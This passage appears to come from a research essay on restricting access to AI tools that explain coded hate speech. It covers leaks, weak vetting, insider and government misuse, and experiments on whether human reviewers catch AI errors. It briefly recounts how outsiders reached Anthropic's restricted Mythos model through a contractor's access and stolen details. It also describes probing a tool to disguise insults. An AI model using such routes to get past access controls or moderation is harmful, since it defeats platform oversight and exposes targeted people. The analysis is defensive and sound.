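
Colleagues share offices, servers and bad security habits, so their risks aren't fully independent, and the true figures would be somewhat lower. But even a very trustworthy workforce would probably leak the weights if all 3,000 moderators had them. Moderators don't need the weights, so a platform can restrict them to ten engineers.

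Outsiders can get access to a restricted model even when it stays on a server, as happened to Anthropic in April 2026. The AI company had limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software, to about 40 companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez, drawing on Bloomberg's investigation, reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026) that a handful of people in a private chat group got in on the day of the announcement. One of them was an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where the model was by using that person's access and details of Anthropic's habits that hackers had earlier taken from a startup called Mercor. They reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks, but they used it continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published.

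Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed David Lindner, a security executive, who thought that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access. He said "it was bound to happen" and that each addition to the group made it more likely. The same reasoning applies to the files in the table.

The group seems to have gained access to the model but not its weights, despite the word "leaked" in the headline. Anthropic could therefore still shut them out, which Meta could not do to people who had downloaded LLaMA. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* adds that Anthropic had found no evidence of effects on its core systems. An explication tool is a much less tempting target than Mythos, but the university teams that build most of these tools also have much less to spend on security than Anthropic.

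For a platform, the worst leak would be of its own tool, because people could then test disguised insults against it without the platform logging their attempts. The platform could retrain the tool to make the leaked copy a less accurate guide to what moderators see. Developers who must hand out files can also give each recipient a slightly different version, so that a leaked copy can be traced to the recipient. That may discourage leaks, but it can't reverse one.

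### Weak vetting

Hugging Face built its gating feature in a hurry in June 2022, in response to GPT-4chan. Kilcher had contacted the company before publishing the model, but the feature wasn't ready. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) notes that users often get past a gate simply by agreeing to share their username and email address. Some developers ask for more information or set specific terms.

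Longpre and colleagues had annotators look up the access conditions of 2,875 models, chosen because each had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week since June 2020. These models account for about half of all downloads from the site. In the part of 2025 that the study covers, gated models received about 3.6% of downloads. Models that only required users to accept conditions received 2.4%, and those that also required them to share information received 1.2%. Through 2022, both shares rounded to zero.

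Gating is becoming more common but remains rare among popular models. The study can't show how common it is among hate speech tools, because few of them would reach a weekly top 200. It also didn't record how many developers read the requests they receive. A developer can learn almost nothing about a stranger's intentions from an email address, and anyone can create a new one in a minute. ToxiGen's creators went a little further and had people state their intentions on a form, according to The Gradient.

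If nearly everyone can get access, the restriction depends on users keeping to the terms they accepted, and developers have little means of checking whether they do. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, studied licences that forbid particular uses, such as harassment or deception. On Hugging Face, 12.1% of licensed models had one. Software can scan public code for signs that a program includes such a model, but these scans can't easily show how people use the program. McDuff and colleagues describe tools for tracking adherence as "severely lacking" and expect universities and small organisations to struggle most. They suggest public channels for complaints, fingerprints that identify a model, and watermarks that identify its output.

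Watermarks would help little. An implied statement is often three or four words long, such as "Foreigners are not trustworthy," which is too short to hide a signal that reliably shows whether a tool or a person wrote it. Anyone who copies the statement can also change a word.

Many users may never see the terms. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from popular models into 136,375 software projects on GitHub. When a project used a model, it replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence 35.5% of the time. Licences written for AI models, which typically restrict how people may use the models, carried over to the project only 0.4% of the time. HIPPO has a licence of this type.

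These figures cover licence documentation. Neither study counted how often users broke the terms or how often developers acted against those who did. A programmer can drop the licence text from a project and never use the model to harass anyone, but the next person to download the project won't see the prohibition. Jewitt and colleagues also built a program that recommends a compatible licence, and it could resolve 86.4% of the conflicts in software applications. The program can restore the terms to a project, but somebody must still enforce them.

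Careful vetting would be better, but it would still admit some people who plan to misuse the tool. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people apply and 20 of them plan to misuse it. A check that catches 80% of those 20 and wrongly refuses 10% of the others would admit 4 misusers and 882 honest applicants, and turn away 98 honest ones. Cutting the number of misusers from 20 to 4 is a large improvement if the developer runs the tool on its own server and reads the logs, but it hardly matters if the developer hands over the files, because any one of the 4 can upload them.

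Nobody knows the real error rates in vetting users. *Beyond Release* (2025), which examines how developers share generative AI, says that choosing the right users is difficult for any developer that selects them by hand. The best available figures come from the programmes through which platforms give researchers data. *The Accountability Paradox* (2025) compiled publicly documented applications from 2023 and 2024 and found that platforms had approved about 34%. They rejected the others mainly over "scope concerns", which have more to do with the research topic than with whether the applicant is dangerous. The compilation is incomplete and not a random sample, so the true approval rate could be quite different.

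A tool sold as being for professionals only can still reach other people, as Clearview AI's app did. The American company presented the app, which matches a photograph of a face against billions of pictures collected from websites, as a tool for the police. In 2020 BuzzFeed News obtained internal company records showing accounts linked to more than 2,200 organisations, including the retailers Macy's and Walmart and the National Basketball Association. Many people had signed up for free trials, sometimes without their employer's knowledge. The *New York Times* found that investors and their friends had also used the app.

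Something similar could happen to a tool "for trained moderators". A company that sells one would have a reason to count advertising agencies, small forums and curious trial users as moderators, and nobody outside the company would see the customer list. If only organisations could apply, and accounts expired when an employee left, people could not get access the way many of Clearview's unofficial users did.

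Clearview differs from an English explication tool in three ways. It gave its users the name of a stranger, which they could hardly get elsewhere, whereas the explication tool adds little to what a general-purpose model can do. University researchers, unlike Clearview, also have no sales targets that would push them to widen access. Finally, Clearview kept its database on its own servers, which made the problem partly reversible, while a court can do little about a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, Clearview agreed to stop giving most private companies access and to end free trials for police officers whose employers hadn't approved them.

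### Misuse by authorised users

Some misusers pass every check because they work for the platform. Two cases show what this can look like, though they involved users' personal data rather than an explication tool.

In 2019 US prosecutors charged Ali Alzabarah, a former Twitter engineer, with spying for Saudi Arabia. They alleged that in 2015 he looked up information on more than 6,000 accounts, including those of critics of the Saudi government. His job was to keep the site running and didn't require him to see users' data. He left for Saudi Arabia before the authorities could arrest him.

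In 2022 ByteDance, which then owned TikTok worldwide, admitted that employees had obtained the data of journalists who were reporting on the company. The employees wanted to find out who was leaking to the press, so they compared the journalists' approximate locations with those of colleagues they suspected. Several of the employees who obtained the data worked in internal audit, which is supposed to catch misconduct.

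There appears to be no public case of a moderator misusing an explication tool. This is weak evidence that such misuse is rare, because few platforms say whether they have such a tool, and platforms have little reason to publicise a breach.

An insider would probably take an up-to-date list of the codes that a platform recognises, or examples of posts that the tool misreads. These would be more valuable than the implied statements, which anyone can write. An insider could also look up what the tool had inferred about a particular person's posts and pass it to an employer, a stalker or a government.

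A tool that runs only inside the moderation queue prevents most of this, because moderators can't search for a person or browse the list of codes. Twitter's case is also a reason to give engineers no more access than their work requires. Logs help if someone outside the team reads them, but those readers need supervision too, as the ByteDance case shows. A moderator could still remember a few codes and tell a friend, but a few codes are much less useful than the whole list.

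### When the employer or the government is the misuser

All these safeguards assume that the organisation that controls the tool wants to prevent misuse. Behrensen (2023), in *Improving AI-mediated Hate Speech Detection*, considers what happens when the organisation doesn't.

Behrensen argues that large platforms need moderation to be usable and can't do it without AI. Current systems are biased and miss context, so improving them makes sense. But a system that understands hints and codes could also expose people who use them to evade their governments, such as protesters in Iran or dissidents in China. Governments already describe criticism as a form of harm. Since the invasion of Ukraine, Russia has punished even mild dissent as defamation of the military. Companies do this too, as when Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, suspended an account that tracked his private plane and called its posts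 doxxing (publishing someone's private details).

Behrensen calls the choice of whether to fix flaws in detection a genuine moral dilemma. Better detection helps people speak on a platform without abuse, but it also makes it easier for a government or a company to silence them, which is some reason to leave the flaws alone.

Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023) raise the same concern about their own work in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*. They compiled a public glossary of 340 English dog whistles, mostly American, with the hidden meaning of each, an explanation and a real example. The glossary is useful for moderation because Perspective rated hateful sentences as far less toxic when a dog whistle replaced the usual name of a group. But they warn that many people use coded language to avoid censorship by authoritarian governments, and that marginalised groups may use it for safety.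 They did not build a detector, and they urge anyone who does to reduce the risk to these people.

A censor may find the finished tool hard to reuse. A model trained on American racist codes won't recognize the puns Chinese dissidents use this month, and Behrensen accepts that people have to supply the missing context. Results from GPT-3 support this. When Mendelsohn and colleagues prompted it with terms from the glossary, it gave the hidden meaning in 8.5% of its answers if the prompt neither explained what a dog whistle is nor hinted at a secret meaning, and in 54.3% if the prompt did both. It also did worse on informal internet codes than on those of mainstream politics. Current models certainly recognize more codes, but they too will lag behind one that a small group invented last week.

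The method transfers much better. Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024), in *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, turned the glossary into a large set of examples in a few steps:

1. They searched Reddit comments and speeches in the US Congress for the glossary's terms and found about 7 million passages. Many were innocent.
2. They took a random sample of about 100,000 passages and gave GPT-4 up to ten at a time, with the term's hidden meaning, and asked which ones used the term in that sense.
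3. They asked three times and kept only the answers that stayed the same.

The researchers published the resulting 16,550 coded examples. In a manual check of 400 of them, 85.3% matched the glossary's meaning, and the figure rose to 89.4% when the researchers also counted terms with a different hidden meaning. In most of the remaining mistakes, the speaker referred to a hidden meaning without wanting to demean anyone. For example, a member of Congress warned that the campaign against terrorism could become a war against Islam.

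A government could follow the same steps with a list of dissidents' codes and any capable language model, so keeping an explication tool built for moderators from the public would hardly slow it down. The list is harder to get than the model, which gives researchers a strong reason not to compile and publish the codes that persecuted groups rely on, even if a model could learn something from them.

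Mistakes and exposure also harm dissidents more than racists. Once people recognise a racist code, its users can no longer deny what they mean, so they switch to another. In 1988 George Bush's presidential campaign attacked his opponent with an advertisement about Willie Horton, a Black prisoner who had committed a rape while on leave from prison. Critics soon called it racist, and Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the name then stopped working as a dog whistle in Congress. Dissidents can change their codes too, but their old posts remain, and a government that has learned to read them can arrest the people who wrote them.

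Restricting the tool to moderators does nothing to prevent censorship when the moderators work for the censor. The censor does the vetting, so they pass it, and they use the tool as their employer intends. Logs that would help an honest platform catch employees misusing the tool instead give a government censor a record of who wrote what and what they supposedly meant.

The available remedies come from outside the moderation team. A developer can refuse to supply certain customers, or build a tool that interprets a post only if it is hostile towards a listed group. A government can get around the second measure by adding "soldiers" to the list, or by modifying the model if it has the weights. Appeals to an independent body and audits by outsiders can expose a platform that removes political criticism as hate. Where courts and regulators answer to the government, appeals and audits are unlikely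 to help, and the main option left is refusing to supply the tool, which only matters if the government can't easily build its own.

This weakens the dilemma somewhat. Behrensen is right that progress in detecting coded speech helps censors as well as moderators. But a powerful state gains little from any single tool, so deliberately keeping a platform's hate speech detection poor would harm the targets of hate and protect dissidents only slightly. The risk is more serious when a small government or company couldn't build such a system but could buy one, especially for a language with few good general-purpose models.

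### What restriction still achieves

Leaks, weak checks and insiders all limit how much misuse a restriction can prevent. But a restriction that fails to stop a determined person can still deter others.

Even a weak gate makes misuse somewhat harder. Kilcher argued that releasing GPT-4chan made little difference because people could do the same harm with existing models. The Gradient replied that a trained model and the code to run it save a would-be misuser several steps that are difficult for someone who can program but doesn't know AI. A gate won't stop a patient person who has a free substitute, but some people act on impulse and give up if they have to fill out a form. The less skill a tool requires, the larger the share of its potential misusers who are likely to be impulsive in this way.

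Logs and named accounts don't prevent the first misuse, but they can limit how long it continues. They also discourage misuse by people who have something to lose, such as a moderator who knows that the platform can trace a leaked list, or a company that would forfeit its contract.

Delay helps most when the information goes out of date. If a list of newly discovered codes leaks after two months, the people who use those codes may have moved on, and moderators will already have used the list for two months. A platform could therefore publish old lists for researchers to study, and people who post hate would learn only what moderators used to recognise. Delay helps much less with a general English model, because substitutes for it keep improving in the meantime.

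The size of these effects is unknown. No published study appears to have measured misuse of an explication tool before and after its developer restricted access, partly because copied output carries no mark of its origin, so nobody can count the hateful posts that came from a particular tool. A platform could get some evidence by opening its own tool to users in a few randomly chosen communities and keeping it closed in others. If public access helps people disguise hate, users in the open communities should post more slightly reworded versions of the same remark, and more of their hateful posts should get past the platform's filters.

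## Whether human review catches the errors and limits the harm

Many developers want a person to check what an explication tool writes before anyone acts on it, as Park and colleagues do for AEGIS. Such a check could serve two purposes:

- Correcting wrong readings: suppose a ferry company posts "Get your bikes out, the islanders are back for the summer" and the tool writes "Islanders steal". A reviewer who reads the post should overrule the tool and leave the post up.
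- Preventing misuse: suppose someone enters thirty versions of an insult to find one that the tool takes for small talk. Somebody has to notice the pattern and cut off that person's access.

Researchers have run several experiments on how well people correct AI interpretations of posts, but nobody appears to have tested how well human review guards against misuse. Reviewers need skill with language to correct an interpretation, but they can catch misuse only if they can see what people do with the tool.

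### Whether explanations make reviewers more accurate

The experiment closest to a real explication tool is *BIASX* (Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, 2023). The researchers recruited 454 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to act as moderators and judge 30 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus. Ten posts were easy, and the other twenty, ten toxic and ten harmless, had fooled a classifier. Some workers saw only the post, some also saw the name of the target group, and the rest saw the post, the group and the implied statement, written by either GPT-3.5 or the researchers. For harmless posts, the explanation gave a reason to leave them alone, such as "Uses profanity without prejudice or hate".

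On the hard toxic posts, GPT-3.5's explanations raised workers' accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, and the researchers' own explanations raised it by 7.2. GPT-3.5 did worse mainly because it was right about only 60% of those posts. Without an explanation, 60.3% of workers failed to flag a post that implied a stereotype about transgender people, and GPT-3.5's explanation raised accuracy on it by 20.5 points. But when GPT-3.5 described another veiled post as harmless, accuracy on that post fell from 55.4% to 39.8%.

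Even the gain of 2.4 points is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues also report that workers got 56.4% of the hard toxic posts right with GPT-3.5's explanations and 64.1% with the researchers' explanations. If 64.1% is 7.2 points better than with no explanation, workers without one scored 56.9%, slightly more than those who had GPT-3.5's help. Zhang and colleagues may have scored the workers' four possible answers, from allowing a post to blocking it, differently for the two sets of figures.

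Workers misjudged more than a third of the hard toxic posts even after reading the researchers' explanations, which were all correct. Current models would surely explain more of these posts correctly, but a better tool would not be enough to make such reviewers reliable.

The workers' opinions were a poor guide to how much the explanations helped. About 77% of those who saw GPT-3.5's explanations said the explanations made them more aware of subtle stereotypes, as did 78% of those who saw the researchers' explanations. A platform that surveys its moderators about a new tool could get equally enthusiastic answers whether or not the tool is usually right.

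Explanations also raised the median time per post from 10.6 seconds to about 15, so a team working the same hours would get through almost 30% fewer posts. That is a serious drawback if, as Tonneau and colleagues found, the number of posts moderators can read is already the main limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest showing explanations only for hard posts. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes a similar system in which software handles easy cases quickly and gives human experts reasons for the hard ones.

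*Hate Explained* (Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) tested a different aid, coloured tags on the words of a post. An intent tag, for example, marks words that threaten or demean a group. The 100 participants each judged around 63 posts from *Latent Hatred*. They were right 79% of the time with intent tags and 67% without tags, while the classifier scored 70%.

The researchers report that people with tags outperformed the classifier by 12.9%, a relative figure equal to 9 percentage points. The 12-point gain over unaided people is the better measure of the tags' effect. Participants scored 66% with randomly placed tags, so the content of the tags helped, not just their presence. They also rated random tags as much less helpful. But when shown a number presented as the classifier's confidence, they rated random numbers as highly as real ones.

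Naming the target group alone helped little in either experiment. Carvallo and colleagues measured 68% accuracy with group tags, one point more than without them. In *BIASX*, workers who saw only the group took about four seconds longer per post, and 56% called the task mentally demanding, compared with 41% of those who also saw the implied statement. Naming the group had greatly improved the explanations that BART wrote for Huang and colleagues, but people can usually see whom a post is about and need more help with what it implies.

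Both experiments used crowdworkers. For *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) instead recruited 25 professional moderators from Snapchat. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, a third with no explanation, a third with the text of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and a third with tags on the words that named the target and attacked it.

The tags saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average 18.14 seconds. The text of the rule saved no time, probably because experienced moderators know the rules by heart, and 12% of them said they ignored it completely. Neither aid changed accuracy significantly. With tags, 36% of the moderators became significantly faster and 12% became slower. All the moderators who slowed down had worked with tags first, so they may still have been getting used to unfamiliar posts.

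A tag can only mark words in the post. "The islanders are back for the summer" has no words that accuse anyone of theft, so only "the islanders" could be tagged. Calabrese and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that other researchers use implied statements for such posts. The time saved at Snapchat is therefore weak evidence that an explication tool would also save time, and the longer times in *BIASX* suggest that it wouldn't.

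An aid's effect can also depend on who the reviewer is. In *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) had 283 crowdworkers judge twelve tweets that a classifier had flagged as anti-Asian, half of them wrongly. One group saw which words had most influenced the classifier, another saw a "counterfactual" (a slightly edited version of the tweet that the classifier no longer flagged), and a third saw only the tweet.

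When shown counterfactuals, Asian participants' discomfort rose by 4.1 points during the task and other participants' by 1.7, on a scale that sums six negative feelings. The Asian participants also finished the twelve tweets faster, in 257 seconds compared with 349 for the others. Participants who saw highlighted words instead, whatever their background, reported a smaller rise in discomfort than those given no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues compared many combinations of aid, group and measure, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

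If the differences are real, a platform that considers only speed would have an incentive to assign these tweets to the people they attack. An implied statement puts the insult in plainer words than the tweet does, so it could well increase discomfort more than a counterfactual does, but the experiment didn't test implied statements.

### When a convincing explanation is wrong

Explanations can persuade people whether or not they are true. In *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation*, Wang, Hee and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 to explain why each of 100 tweets was hateful, and why it was not. They then had 2,400 crowdworkers in the United States rate the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful). The table gives the average ratings.

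| Explanation shown | Tweets labelled not hateful | Tweets labelled hateful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Why it is hateful | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Why it is not hateful | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both, side by side | 3.14 | 3.97 |

An argument that a harmless tweet was hateful raised its hatefulness rating by about half a point, and an argument that a hateful tweet was harmless lowered its rating by 0.4 points. When people saw both arguments, the average rating barely changed. After converting the ratings into verdicts, the researchers report that explanations led people to misclassify roughly 20% of the tweets.

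That 20% probably overstates the effect. It counts tweets whose majority verdict differed between people who saw an explanation and people who didn't. Each verdict came from only three people, and the original annotators had disagreed on half of the tweets, so some verdicts would have differed even if nobody had seen an explanation. Calabrese and colleagues cite earlier research in which non-professionals often changed their minds about a post over time without any new information. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence that people were persuaded.

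Showing both sides can also produce more text than people will read. A longer version, in which GPT-3 reasoned step by step for each side, changed fewer verdicts than the short version but averaged 173 words. Of the 300 people who received it, 69 never scrolled down to read all of it. A moderator with 15 seconds per post wouldn't have time to read it all.

Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) measure over-reliance more clearly in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, because they controlled when the AI was wrong. They asked 450 crowdworkers in Germany to report illegal posts in a simulated social media feed and choose the law each post broke. The illegal posts involved hate speech, incitement, banned symbols or drug sales. A third of the participants had no help, a third saw one suggested law with a reason, and a third saw arguments for and against several laws. Everyone with AI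 help got good advice on one illegal post and bad advice on another.

With a single suggestion, participants chose the right law 86.7% of the time when the AI was right and 46.0% of the time when it was wrong. With arguments for and against, the figures were 82.0% and 74.0%. Wrong advice misled participants most when it was nearly right, such as when it named the law on incitement for a post that broke the law on hate speech. Advice that had nothing to do with the post misled far fewer.

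These figures show how accurate an AI must be before a single suggestion is the better design. If the AI is right with probability $p$, the two designs do equally well when

$$0.867p + 0.460(1-p) = 0.820p + 0.740(1-p)$$

People do better with arguments for and against than with a single suggestion when the model is right less than about 86% of the time ($p \approx 0.86$). GPT-3.5 was right about 60% of the hard toxic posts in *BIASX*. If the same percentages applied to those posts, reviewers would be right 70% of the time with a single suggestion and 79% with both sides. The threshold is approximate because the difference between 86.7% and 82.0% may be due to chance, and choosing a law is a different task from judging an insinuation.

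For an explication tool, showing both sides would mean putting "The post implies that islanders steal" next to "The post welcomes the islanders back". Decisions would take longer. When the AI was right, the median decision took 236 seconds with arguments for both sides and 204 seconds with a single suggestion. Showing both sides also didn't make people more lenient. When the AI suggested a law that was too broad, most participants with either kind of help still chose a severe penalty such as removal.

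Explication tools often make mistakes that are nearly right. GPT-2 wrote a fluent, on-topic sentence that named white people as the target of a tweet attacking minorities. *Explain the Flag* (2026) describes a newer system that explains hate speech. Its 18 annotators remarked that it sometimes exaggerated how toxic a text was. Exaggerations are hard to spot because they are mostly true. By contrast, a Llama model in *SMARTER* explained that a joke about building a wall to keep out merpeople was ironic, then labelled the post "Threatening", so anyone who reads both the explanation and the label can see that something is wrong.

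People also follow suggestions that come without arguments. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) had 410 crowdworkers label the themes in conversations about vaccines and city life. When workers labelled the vaccine conversations without help, the majority agreed with 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When they saw the suggestions first, the majority agreed with 81% to 87%. The suggestions saved no time, but they made workers more confident.

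*The explanation makes sense* (2026) reports the same combination in a study where 124 people judged the political leaning of news articles. GPT-4's explanations made them more confident, and they moved towards its answers even when these differed from the reference labels. A moderator's confidence is therefore weak evidence that they have checked the AI's reading.

Neither of those tasks involved hate speech, but both are fairly similar to judging implicit hate because they allow more than one reasonable answer. In the *Latent Hatred* project, three annotators often disagreed about implicit hate. A reviewer with no firm opinion has little reason to reject a plausible suggestion.

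The layout of the screen also affects how many errors reviewers correct. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions, and they corrected the AI less often when doing so took extra effort. If moderators can accept the tool's reading with one click but must write a justification to reject it, tired moderators will accept too many readings. The platform could require a reason for both decisions, or for neither.

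AI assistance helps reviewers most when it points out something they have missed. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) asked 232 crowdworkers to judge whether conversations between people and chatbots were toxic. All participants saw how one demographic group had rated each conversation, and their answers counted as correct if they matched the majority view of a much larger panel. With only those ratings, participants were right 49.8% of the time. Adding a direct prediction from an accurate model didn't help (48.2%). Adding short descriptions of details that the demographic group tended to overlook raised accuracy to 60.9%.

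A correct implied statement gives this kind of help because it contains the step that a reader of the post may have missed, while a bare label such as "hateful" does not. A platform that showed moderators only the label to limit leaks would therefore probably lose much of the benefit.

### Whether training helps

One reason to restrict a tool to trained moderators is that people expect them to resist bad explanations better than the public would. Only one of these experiments, at Snapchat, used professionals. Carvallo and colleagues call their participants moderators but recruited them on Clickworker, another site for small paid tasks. Five senior moderators helped choose the posts but did not take part in the test.

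In the Snapchat study, Calabrese and colleagues gave moderators wrong explanations for 10% of the posts. With tags, the moderators made about 2,000 judgments on those posts, and their accuracy did not change significantly, which is encouraging. But crowdworkers in *BIASX* did much worse on a post with a wrong explanation.

But training is only one difference between the experiments. The Snapchat moderators saw tags, which are easier to check against the post than a sentence about its hidden meaning. At least 80% of what they saw was correct, because people had written the explanations. The researchers chose not to use a model because the best one available scored only 53 out of 100 on this task. Most of the posts were also hateful, so a moderator who distrusted an explanation would still usually be right to remove the post.

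Professionals also differed a great deal from one another. Without explanations, the 25 moderators agreed with the dataset's labels on anywhere from 73% to 92% of the posts. Those labels came from crowdworkers, so some of the disagreements may be the crowdworkers' mistakes. Still, trained moderators evidently vary widely in skill or in what they count as hate.

A better experiment would give professionals and crowdworkers the same veiled posts with the same implied statements, some of them wrong. If professionals overruled the wrong statements more often, that would support giving professionals the tool first. Until someone runs it, it is reasonable to expect training to help somewhat, because moderators know the rules and see many similar posts. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest testing whether experts follow AI suggestions less than crowdworkers do.

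Even if training made moderators much more accurate, it would not necessarily make them more honest, and a moderator who is excellent at reading insinuations would also be better at writing them.

### What a reviewer can see of misuse

A human reviewer who checks the queue can prevent a wrong removal, such as that of the ferry company's post, and can keep the tool's output from reaching people outside the moderation team. If the platform planned to send "Islanders steal" to the author as the reason for a removal, the reviewer could replace it with "This post stereotypes people from the islands".

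A reviewer can do nothing about copies of the tool or its training data that other people already have. The recommendation that a human check AEGIS's output protects people only if the operator follows it, and someone misusing the tool would skip that step. Review can detect misuse only when queries pass through a system the operator controls, so the misusers it can detect are mostly insiders and people using a hosted tool to test the wording of an insult. Sekwenz and colleagues note that their experiment's sessions were too short to assess adversarial misuse over time. The other experiments couldn't assess it either, because their participants had no reason to abuse the AI.

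To detect misuse, a platform would need reviewers to look at how people use the tool as well as at the posts. That requires query logs, a way to sample them, and a second person to review them.

A log should record who entered each text, when, the tool's output, and which post on the platform the text came from. The last item is especially useful because moderators normally ask about posts that already exist, so a series of similar texts that match no post would stand out. The clearest sign of misuse would be a sentence that first appeared on the platform after someone had entered it in the tool. A platform can search for such matches automatically, at least when the misuser posts the sentence unchanged. A university that hosts a tool can't, because it doesn't see what people post elsewhere.

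Nobody can read every log, so reviewers would have to check a sample. They should sample whole sessions, because a single query from a misuser looks just like a moderator's. Suppose reviewers check a share $s$ of sessions, picked at random, and recognise misuse in a share $r$ of the bad sessions they check. The chance of catching someone who misuses the tool in $k$ sessions is

$$1-(1-sr)^k$$

The table assumes that reviewers recognise 80% of the bad sessions they read. All the numbers are invented.

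| Share of sessions checked | 1 bad session | 10 bad sessions | 50 bad sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 33.1% |
| 5% | 4.0% | 33.5% | 87.0% |
| 20% | 16.0% | 82.5% | over 99.9% |

Random sampling would thus find people who misuse the tool regularly and miss most of those who do it once. Someone may need only one session to learn how to hide a particular insult. Automatic searches for repeated rewording could improve the odds of catching such users by directing reviewers to the most suspicious sessions.

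Such searches would also flag honest people, including moderators who reword a post because they don't trust the tool's first answer. Suppose 3 of a platform's 3,000 moderators misuse the tool, and a search flags 90% of misusers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag about 3 misusers and 30 honest moderators, so a flag would be enough to justify investigating someone but not dismissing them.

That investigation is a different job from working through a queue. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) describes abuse investigations as manual work for experts, separate from content moderation. Language models could help with part of the investigation. The survey of abuse detection suggests they could read moderators' written decisions and point out vague reasoning or misunderstandings. This could identify careless moderators, but it could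 miss dishonest ones who write clear reasons.

Because insiders can misuse a tool, someone outside their team should read the logs. A second person can also help correct misreadings, but only if that person judges the post before seeing the tool's answer or the first moderator's decision. When Schroeder and colleagues highlighted GPT-4's suggestions on the screen in advance, full agreement among five workers rose from 8% to 38% because they had all seen the same suggestion, not because they had become better judges. Similarly, two moderators who both read "Islanders steal" first could make the same mistake and take their agreement as confirmation.

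To measure its tool's accuracy, a platform also needs some posts that moderators have judged without the tool's help. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 when compared with the labels of unaided workers, but 0.79 when compared with the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions. A platform that tests its explication tool against the decisions of moderators who use it would likewise overestimate the tool's accuracy.

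Having a second moderator judge every post would roughly double the reading time, but checking a sample is manageable. If a tool saved as much time as the tags did at Snapchat, moderators could use that time to give about 7% of posts a second, unaided judgment. If it slowed moderators down as much as the explanations in *BIASX* did, the platform would have to hire people for the second check or leave more posts unread.

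## What it costs to confine the output to moderators

Even a restriction that worked perfectly would have drawbacks. Moderators would have to read everything the tool produces, and nobody else could use its interpretations, even people with good reasons to.

### What moderators have to read

Reading hate speech at work already harms moderators. Jafari and Allan, in *Reducing the Emotional Distress of Content Moderators through LLM-based Target Substitution*, cite a *Guardian* report that more than 140 Facebook moderators had been diagnosed with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. An explication tool could add to the strain, because a moderator who handles 200 veiled posts in a shift would also read 200 explicit versions of them.

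To protect moderators, researchers have tried the opposite: softening the text. In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 80 people in South Korea to moderate 100 comments, half of them hateful, for a fictional news site. Only 11 of the 80 had ever moderated an online community. One group of 20 saw the original comments. A second saw them with the target hidden behind a grey bar. A third saw milder wording that GPT-4o had written in place of the insults, such as "embarrassing moment" for "downfall". The fourth saw both changes and could click to reveal the original words.

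| What the group saw | Severity rating of hateful comments (1 to 5) | Emotional balance, before / after | Fatigue, before / after | Minutes for 100 comments | Hateful comments deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.94 | 12.0 / 2.0 | 2.6 / 9.1 | 18.1 | 62% |
| Target hidden | 3.56 | 10.7 / 2.7 | 2.3 / 6.2 | 18.1 | 54% |
| Insults softened | 3.66 | 10.4 / 0.2 | 2.8 / 8.4 | 26.1 | 67% |
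| Both, original on request | 3.58 | 10.4 / −0.3 | 3.8 / 10.5 | 25.2 | 71% |

Emotional balance runs from −24 to 24, and higher is better. Everyone felt worse and more tired afterwards, and the groups did not differ significantly on either measure. With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The differences in how much hate people deleted may also be due to chance. The lower severity ratings are statistically significant, but people rated the version they were shown, so the ratings mainly confirm that they found the softened text less severe.

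Among participants who saw the milder wording, 75% agreed that it protected their well-being. In interviews, people described the changes as a buffer that gave them time to prepare, and some felt less at risk of absorbing the commenters' opinions. Park and colleagues suggest that spending longer on each softened comment and having to work out its original wording may have cancelled out the benefit. One participant admitted to imagining the worst case and deleting comments on that basis. Sessions of about 20 minutes may also have been too short to show a benefit that would build up over a working day.

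Jafari and Allan had a language model keep the insult in each post but replace the targeted group with a fictional one. In their invented example, a complaint about bakers became a complaint about hobbits. Their 25 participants were students who were women, Muslims or members of the LGBTQ community. Each judged 40 posts from datasets that include *Latent Hatred*, half of them with the target replaced. On a scale from 0 to 1, average distress fell from 0.54 to 0.46 for posts about the participant's own group and from 0.57 to 0.42 for posts about other groups.

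Accuracy also fell, from 0.83 to 0.72 with the target replaced. Because 80% of the posts were hateful, the students would have scored 0.80 by calling every post hateful. They got 28% of the posts wrong, and only 20% were harmless, so they must have missed at least a tenth of the hateful ones.

The students also rated their distress after each set of ten posts. It rose by a median of 2 points out of 10 after original posts and 1 point after altered ones, but this comparison includes only the 12 people who answered all the questions.

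The loss of accuracy makes sense for implicit hate, because the targeted group is part of the evidence that a comment is hateful. Readers recognize the remark about locking up bikes as an insult only if they know the stereotype about islanders, and there is no such stereotype about hobbits. A *HateBuffer* participant made a similar point about a comment that blamed women for the country's downfall. She would not have considered it hate speech if it had blamed criminals.

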